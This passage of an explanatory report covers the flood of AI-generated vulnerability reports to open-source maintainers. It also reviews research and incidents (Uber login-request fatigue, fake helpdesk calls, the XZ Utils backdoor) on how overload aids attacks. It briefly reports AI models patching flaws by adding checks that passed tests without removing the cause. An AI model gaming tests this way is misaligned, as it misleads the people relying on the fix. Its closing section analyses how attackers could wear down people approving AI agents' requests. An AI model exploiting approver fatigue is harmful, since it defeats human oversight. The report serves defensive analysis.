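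Even with the higher count, more flaws had been reported than patched. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97, according to the dashboard's figures in a message archived by Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists.

| Date | Reported | Patched | Share patched | Still unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% | 1,499 |
| 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | 4,458 |

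The share of reports with a patch doubled, but the number of reports without one tripled. Over those five months, Anthropic's total grew by about 21 reports a day and the number of patches by about three a day. Patches lag behind reports, so some of the unpatched reports are just recent.

Not all of the 4,458 are dangerous flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without a check by an outside security firm, and warns that these may include false positives. Judging by curl's experience, many may be ordinary bugs. But curl is unusually well examined, so a scan of a neglected project could find a larger number of dangerous flaws.

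Anthropic also has a backlog. Its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November, and the six outside firms it pays had reviewed 6,376 of them, or 17%. The firms confirmed 94.2% of those as real. That figure includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). A maintainer may still decide that a confirmed flaw isn't worth a security notice.

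OSS Scanner relieves this bottleneck by letting projects receive reports that nobody has checked, which leaves the checking to the maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed and recommends the service only to those that can keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

Some of the unchecked reports also repeated one another. Poireault writes that Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 by early October, yet the November dashboard shows 3,225. Anthropic says the number fell because it stopped counting duplicates of its own findings and because some reports were withdrawn. The ledger counts only Anthropic's own repeats as duplicates, so the jump in duplicates does not support VulnCheck's interpretation that other people were finding the flaws first. Garrity did, however, find 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported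 them.

The models' severity ratings were of limited help in deciding what to read first. Among findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, the top two categories, so its ratings barely narrowed the queue. Maintainers rated 51.3% of the same findings high or critical. They usually rate a flaw only when they publish a notice about it, so this comparison probably leaves out most of the reports they dismissed.

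Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic benefits from a reputation for finding many flaws, and VulnCheck sells data that helps companies decide which flaws to fix.

### More recorded flaws for every one exploited

Each published flaw creates work for the organisations that use the software, which must decide whether it affects them and how quickly to install the fix. VulnCheck counted 93,450 CVE records published in 2026 by 9 November. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found the first evidence of real attacks for 495 flaws in the first half of the year, equal to 1.4% of the number published in that period. These figures imply about 35,000 publications in those six months, or roughly 200 a day, and about 440 a day since the start of July.

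The 1.4% share was down from 1.9% a year earlier because the number of published flaws grew, while attacks on new flaws did not. VulnCheck (2026) found that attackers had exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. Attackers exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that AI tools had found (1.3%), about the same share as for other flaws. These percentages could still rise, since attackers sometimes begin to use a flaw months after its publication.

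For the people who install fixes, this lowers the share of notices that matter, so they have to look at more notices to find each important one. The flaws are real, so a more accurate detector would not shorten the list. Good predictions of which flaws attackers will use would help, and companies such as VulnCheck sell them.

### Whether AI can do the checking

AI can also do some of the maintainers' work. Stenberg notes that AI-written reports now often include a good reproducer, a small program that triggers the problem. Building one used to be one of the hardest parts of writing a report and now takes "a prompt or two". A maintainer can run the reproducer and tell within minutes whether the problem exists. If this cut the check in the earlier example from two hours to 20 minutes, an hour of writing would create four hours of checking instead of 24.

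A reproducer doesn't show whether the problem is a vulnerability. Deciding this was the hard part of handling curl's 45 reports, of which 41 described real problems and only five described vulnerabilities. Stenberg finds AI models still bad at telling vulnerabilities from other problems, but adds that human reporters are too.

Bugcrowd uses AI to rank reports, remove duplicates and send each report to the right person. The company doesn't say how often the AI makes mistakes, and the harm from such a filter depends on what it discards. Suppose 150 of 1,000 reports are genuine, and a filter removes 80% of the false reports and 5% of the genuine ones. People then have about 312 reports to read, which saves nearly 1,400 hours if each report takes two hours, but they miss seven or eight real flaws. A project that can't read all 1,000 reports anyway would probably gain from the filter, unless one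 of the missed flaws is critical.

Repair is harder to automate. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, of the password company 1Password) tested whether two AI models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, could fix six serious and complex flaws. A fix counted as successful only if it closed every known route of attack and left the program's normal behaviour unchanged. Both models had a low success rate. They often repaired only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that passed the tests without removing the cause. The six flaws were unusually difficult, and the models' developers have since released stronger ones, so the result may understate how well AI can now make routine repairs.

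At curl, a few of the fixes that came with the 45 reports were almost exactly right, but the maintainers more often had to work through the long reports and write their own fixes. Someone still has to check the suggested fixes, because one finding got the problem backwards and applying its fix automatically would have added a vulnerability to curl.

Checking each finding before sending it also works. KIberblick's publisher runs an AI-supported search in which every finding gets a second check and a demonstration before a maintainer sees it. The publisher says it has reported 120 findings in 15 projects, and that maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The checking keeps this programme far smaller than Anthropic's.

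Large companies have repaired flaws faster by spending more. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Few open-source projects can hire enough people to keep up with a rise in reports.

### Serious reports during the flood

All these figures count reports, patches and backlogs. They don't measure how well maintainers recognize serious flaws in the reports. A flood of reports might take up maintainers' time without affecting this ability, or it might cause someone to dismiss a report of a serious flaw.

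In the autumn of 2026, curl's team recognised a serious report while handling a flood of others. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), Stenberg announced a high-severity flaw, only the third since 2021. To fix it sooner, the team published the next release on 14 October, after six weeks instead of the usual eight. By then, the release covered 24 vulnerabilities. This is evidence that overloaded reviewers can still spot a serious flaw, but one case doesn't show how often they do.

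Reports could also get lost. The curl project refuses emailed reports because it loses track of them. According to Stenberg's weekly email of 16 October 2026, the team stopped handling new reports for a few days to prepare the release, so a critical one arriving then might have waited. The titles of the new public reports don't always mention security, and in *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026), Stenberg hopes other people will react if the team overlooks one.

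The public route also depends on reporters to judge severity correctly, since a critical flaw labelled "low" would be visible to attackers at once. Stenberg considers the risk small because researchers almost never understate a problem. In recent years, the team could also tell quickly that more than 90% of reports were below high severity. These quick judgments keep the queue manageable, but a serious flaw that looked minor would also get only a quick look.

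Fresh experts could re-examine a random sample of rejected reports to measure how many were wrongly rejected. At two hours each, 100 reports would take 200 hours, and if 1 rejected report in 100 were serious, there would still be a 37% chance of finding none. It would take less time to compare each newly confirmed flaw with older rejected reports and see whether someone had already described it. Because curl now handles most of its reports in public, outsiders could do this without taking any of the maintainers' time.

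## Floods that open the way to a second attack

AI-written reports have taken up much of the curl maintainers' time, but there is no sign that anyone sent them to cover up something else. Tag and colleagues argued in 2022 that people whose attention is saturated become easier targets for other attacks. Experiments with fraudulent emails and security warnings give this claim mixed support. In several real break-ins, attackers first flooded or pressured their victims, though not always to tire them out.

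### The evidence behind the original claim

Tag and colleagues relied on a review of social engineering research, *Human Cognition through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* (Montañez, Golob and Xu, 2020). Its introduction lists high workload, high stress and low vigilance among the conditions that make people more susceptible. The body of the review cites direct evidence for workload, but notes that nobody had examined the direct effects of acute stress.

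The review cites one study on vigilance, which measured how well 621 people found details in six photographs but did not measure the vigilance decrement. Montañez and colleagues call for more research on the decrement and add that most laboratory vigilance tasks are dull and undemanding, unlike work in a busy office. The two effects that would matter most in a long, stressful flood were therefore untested.

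Even the workload evidence was modest. *Why Employees (Still) Click on Phishing Links* (Jalali, Bruckes and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of staff at American hospitals, taken about six weeks after a security company sent them fake phishing emails, which imitate a trusted sender. The survey included people who had clicked and people who hadn't. Among the 397 employees analysed, those who felt more rushed and pressured at work were somewhat more likely to have clicked (standardised coefficient 0.16), but the number of emails they received per day made no significant difference. The whole statistical model explained only about 4% of the variation in clicking, and the final sample included only about an eighth of the people invited.

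*MORPHEUS* (Desolda, Greco and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 50 human factors in computer security and 302 documented interactions between them. It treats susceptibility as changing with a person's situation, but because it only lists reported links, it doesn't show how much a given rise in workload increases the risk. It also describes an earlier review of 32 predictors of phishing susceptibility that found no single strong one. Controlled experiments test the effect of workload more directly.

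### Phishing emails under load

In two online experiments, Lu, Jiang and colleagues asked people to judge emails while remembering something else. Y94's *Multitasking Makes Workers More Vulnerable To Phishing Scams* (2025), a radio station's summary, reports more than 900 participants, some of whom had to remember eight digits and others only two. The higher memory load reduced accuracy. Parker (2025) writes in *Multitasking Raises Risk of Phishing, UAlbany Study Finds* that accuracy "plummeted", but the effect in the first experiment was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

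The number of emails can matter too. *So Many Phish, So Little Time* (Sarno and Neider, 2021) reports three experiments in which people classified emails. A high email load could make the task seem harder in the first experiment, and it lowered accuracy in the third when half of the emails were phishing. Participants were close to guessing in all three, which left little room for their performance to get worse.

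In other experiments, phishing emails arrived among ordinary ones while people did office work. In *The Impact of Workload on Phishing Susceptibility* (Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues, 2024), 26 people each completed two 15-minute sessions, one with 15 emails and one with 30. Each session included two phishing emails. Participants spent about half as long on each email in the busier session, but 8 clicked on a phishing link or attachment, compared with 12 in the quieter one. The difference in clicks could easily be due to chance.

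In the busy session, 8 people clicked on the phishing email that seemed relevant to their task, and nobody clicked on the irrelevant one. In the quiet session, 11 people clicked on the relevant email and 5 on the other. The main change was in clicks on the irrelevant email. One participant in the quiet session finished the work early, went back to the less relevant emails and clicked on phishing links. The researchers' next paper cites this experiment as evidence that people are more susceptible to relevant phishing emails when they are busy, but the counts don't support that, because fewer people clicked on the relevant email in the busy session.

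That next paper, Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes on the Phish(er)*, describes an experiment with 115 people and more convincing phishing emails.

| Experiment | People | Heavier load | Result under heavier load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Over 900 | Eight digits to remember instead of two | Lower accuracy |
| Zhuo and colleagues, first experiment | 26 | 30 emails instead of 15 | 8 people clicked instead of 12 (not significant) |
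| Zhuo and colleagues, second experiment | 115 | 30 emails instead of 20 | People fell for 2.60 of 4 phishing emails instead of 2.79 (not significant) |

The second experiment was a weak test of overload. Physical signs of stress differed little between the groups. All but one of the 115 participants fell for at least one phishing email, so the emails may have been too convincing for extra time to help. Participants blamed time pressure in 69 of their 226 explanations, but those with fewer emails did no better.

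The results may conflict because people had different tasks. An office worker with too many emails can ignore a phishing email, in which case the attack fails. Participants in the experiments by Lu and colleagues had to judge each message, as a fraud reviewer has to judge each payment. Those experiments are therefore closer to review work, although remembering digits is an artificial burden. A flood may help an attacker more when the attack depends on a reviewer overlooking something than when it depends on a victim finding time to open a message.

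### Security warnings that interrupt

Overload can also affect how people respond to a warning about an attack. In *More Harm Than Good?*, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016) tested warnings that interrupted another task. In their first experiment, 24 people learned which permissions they should never give a browser add-on and had to pass a quiz. They then had about seven seconds to accept or reject each add-on. The warnings appeared while they were holding a seven-digit code in memory, after they had recalled it, or when they had no code to remember.

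Each of the 24 participants saw 18 warnings in each condition, giving 432 responses per condition. They went against their training in 99 cases (23%) while holding the code in memory, 38 (9%) after recalling it and 32 (7%) when there was no code. The error rate was about three times as high during the memory task as with no task. The statistical test overstates the certainty because it treated each person's responses as independent. When the warning interrupted the memory task, brain scans showed less activity in a region that helps people recall facts. Participants may have had trouble recalling the rules they had learned.

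The second experiment involved 856 people who thought they were helping to build a video archive. A message from the Chrome browser offering to remove unwanted software appeared once, at one of nine moments. When it interrupted a task such as typing or watching a video, 74% to 87% of people ignored it. This fell to 44% to 46% when it appeared before or between tasks, and to 22% to 24% when people were waiting for a page or a file. Jenkins and colleagues counted a click on either button as a response, even if it dismissed the message, so the lower figures show that more people reacted, but not that they made the right decision.

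Neither experiment tested a flood, but a flood makes interruptions more likely because it leaves fewer quiet moments. The fraud reviewer who can finish 12 payments an hour is busy 75% of the time when 9 arrive an hour, and 92% of the time when 11 do. If the reviewer ignores 80% of warnings that interrupt a case and 23% of those that arrive in a free moment, that increase in arrivals would raise the share of warnings ignored from 66% to 75%. The share would reach 80% once the reviewer had no free time. In this example, interruptions during normal work cause most of the harm, and the flood adds less.

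### Repeated login requests at Uber

Many companies protect accounts with a second step after the password. An app on the employee's phone shows a login request, and the employee taps "approve" or "deny". Someone who has stolen the password can trigger many of these requests by repeatedly trying to log in.

In September 2022, an attacker triggered repeated login approval requests to an Uber contractor. According to Uber, the attacker had probably bought the contractor's password from criminals. The need for approval kept the attacker out at first, but the contractor eventually accepted a request. The attacker then gained access to several other employees' accounts and to internal tools.

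This flood overcame the contractor's initial refusal. In Huang and Zhu's model, decoy alarms hide a real attack, but here every request was a real attempt to get in, and the attacker needed only one approval. Even if the contractor stayed equally careful throughout, a 1% chance of mistakenly approving each request would give a 39% chance of approving at least one of 50. The incident shows that repeated requests can work, but it doesn't prove that approval fatigue was the cause.

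The contractor may also have accepted a request because the attacker offered that as a way to end the flood. A person who claimed to be the attacker said he had posed as Uber's IT staff and told the contractor that the requests would stop once the contractor accepted one. Uber doesn't mention this in its account.

### Full inboxes and false helpdesks

Other attackers create a flood so that they can offer to fix it. In May 2024, Microsoft described a criminal group that signed victims up to large numbers of mailing lists to fill their inboxes with unwanted messages. A caller claiming to be from technical support then offered to fix the problem and persuaded the victim to open Quick Assist, a Windows program that lets another person control the computer remotely. Some of these attacks ended with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

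Here the flood created a need for help. It also made the caller more believable, because the inbox really was full and an employee might assume that only the company's own technicians could know that. Even a rested, attentive person could believe this story, so the attack could work even if cognitive load had no effect on judgment. Stress and lost time may still have made victims more willing to accept help.

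Criminals who have stolen from an account may also flood the victim's inbox with hundreds of newsletters to hide the bank's notice about the payment. If 1,000 unwanted emails arrive in an hour and the victim takes two seconds to delete each one, clearing them takes about 33 minutes, and the victim has to recognise the bank's notice at that speed. This is much closer to the use of decoy alarms, because the attack works only if the victim overlooks the notice.

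### The XZ Utils backdoor

A slower form of pressure preceded the attack on XZ Utils, one of the most serious known against open-source software. XZ Utils is a set of file-compression tools that most versions of Linux include. Lasse Collin had maintained it largely alone for years when, in 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful changes.

In 2022, other accounts complained on the project's mailing list that work was too slow and urged Collin to hand over some control. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems, among other things, had limited what he could do, and that the project was an unpaid hobby. Jia Tan later became a maintainer and, in early 2024, released two versions with a hidden backdoor that could have given an attacker control of certain Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it in late March while investigating why logins took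 about half a second longer than usual. The affected versions had not yet reached most systems.

The complaints were too few to count as a flood, and Collin was overstretched before they arrived. They increased his need for help, and Jia Tan was available to provide it. Many people who have studied the messages suspect that the complaining accounts were part of the same operation, but nobody has publicly proved it. The backdoor was hidden in test files and release packages, not in a mass of messages.

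The attack also took more than two years, so it has little in common with the short lapses of attention in the email experiments. An overloaded person may make a bad decision about whom to trust even after weeks of thought, because the alternative is to carry on alone.

### Whether a flood puts people on guard

A flood may also alert its victims. Someone whose phone shows 30 login requests in ten minutes has good reason to suspect an attack, and the Uber contractor did not approve the first requests. A company that investigates a sudden burst of requests or emails could discover a stolen password it would otherwise have missed.

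Zhuo and colleagues cite a simulated phishing study in which people under high cognitive load were less susceptible to phishing if the load came from checking whether messages were legitimate. This exception matters for fraud reviewers and security analysts because checking for deception is their job. Parker reports that in experiments by Lu and colleagues, messages that threatened a penalty or a locked account also drew closer scrutiny, even without a reminder about phishing.

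But people can be on guard against the wrong thing. Acute stress can fix attention on its source, an effect that Montañez and colleagues call attentional tunnelling. If a flood of emails makes an employee worry about their inbox, they might inspect every email carefully and still trust the false helpdesk caller who offers to clear it.

The incidents can't show which effect is more common, because floods that put people on guard rarely make the news. If attackers tried this on 1,000 employees and succeeded with five, the public might hear only about the five. Judging the flood's effect would also require knowing how many employees the same callers could have deceived without one.

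### Defences that change the task

In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, reminding people to watch for phishing improved their accuracy in detecting it and reduced the harm from a high memory load. The gain was larger for messages that promised a reward. Binghamton University, where one of the researchers works, suggests building such reminders into email and chat programs. But a reminder relies on an overloaded person paying more attention, and in a flood it is one more thing to read. Other defences depend less on the person being careful.

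Number matching stops an absent-minded tap from approving an attacker's login request. The login page displays a short number, which the user has to type into the phone app instead of just tapping "approve". An employee who hasn't tried to log in doesn't see the number. The American cybersecurity agency CISA recommended the method in October 2022, and Microsoft made it compulsory for approval requests in its login app in May 2023.

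Number matching wouldn't stop a caller posing as the helpdesk, who can read the number out to the victim. A physical security key gives better protection because it works only with the genuine website, and a remote attacker can't make it send a stream of requests. Companies can also limit how many login requests an account may generate, although a low limit could let an attacker lock the real employee out.

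A company can defend against fake support calls by blocking remote-control programs that its own technicians don't use. This works even if the victim believes the caller. A rule that employees must hang up and phone the helpdesk themselves is cheaper, but it depends on them remembering it under stress.

Jenkins and colleagues recommend that software wait for a pause before displaying a warning, but only if the warning isn't urgent. A reviewer in the middle of a flood may not pause for hours, so the software would eventually have to interrupt or send the warning to someone else.

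For projects like XZ Utils, a second person could approve each release, and a program could build the release directly from the public code. Part of the attack was in the release packages but not in the public code, so automatically comparing the two might have exposed it. Finding a trustworthy second person is harder, since the project was vulnerable because it had too few people.

### How far this applies to reviewers of AI outputs

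None of these floods consisted of AI outputs, and the victims weren't reviewing cases referred by an AI system. Any conclusion about people who review AI outputs is therefore an inference, and it is stronger for some parts of an attack than for others.

The inference is fairly strong for approval requests from AI agents. As with the login requests, one wrong approval can be enough, and an attacker who can make an agent keep asking gets many chances. The user of an agent may be easier to wear down than the Uber contractor, because requests are a normal part of the work and don't suggest an attack. A form of number matching might also help. For example, the user could be required to type a database's name before the agent deletes it, although people who did this 50 times a day might start copying names without thinking.

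There is a moderately strong case that attackers could offer false help to overloaded review teams. A bank whose review queue suddenly tripled might welcome a call from someone claiming to represent the software's supplier. Open-source maintainers already receive more AI-written reports than they can comfortably check, and a newcomer who offered to sort them would be welcome for the same reason Jia Tan was. The reports need not be malicious, since an attacker can exploit a flood that other people caused.

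The evidence is weakest for the general claim that saturated reviewers become easier to deceive in unrelated ways. This claim rests mainly on artificial memory tasks and on correlations with how busy people feel, while the two office experiments found no increase in successful phishing. Many large banks already use fake phishing emails for training, and they could test the claim by sending these emails to fraud reviewers on busy and quiet days. If 10% of reviewers clicked on quiet days and 15% on busy ones, a bank would need about 700 emails for each kind of day to have a good chance of detecting the difference.
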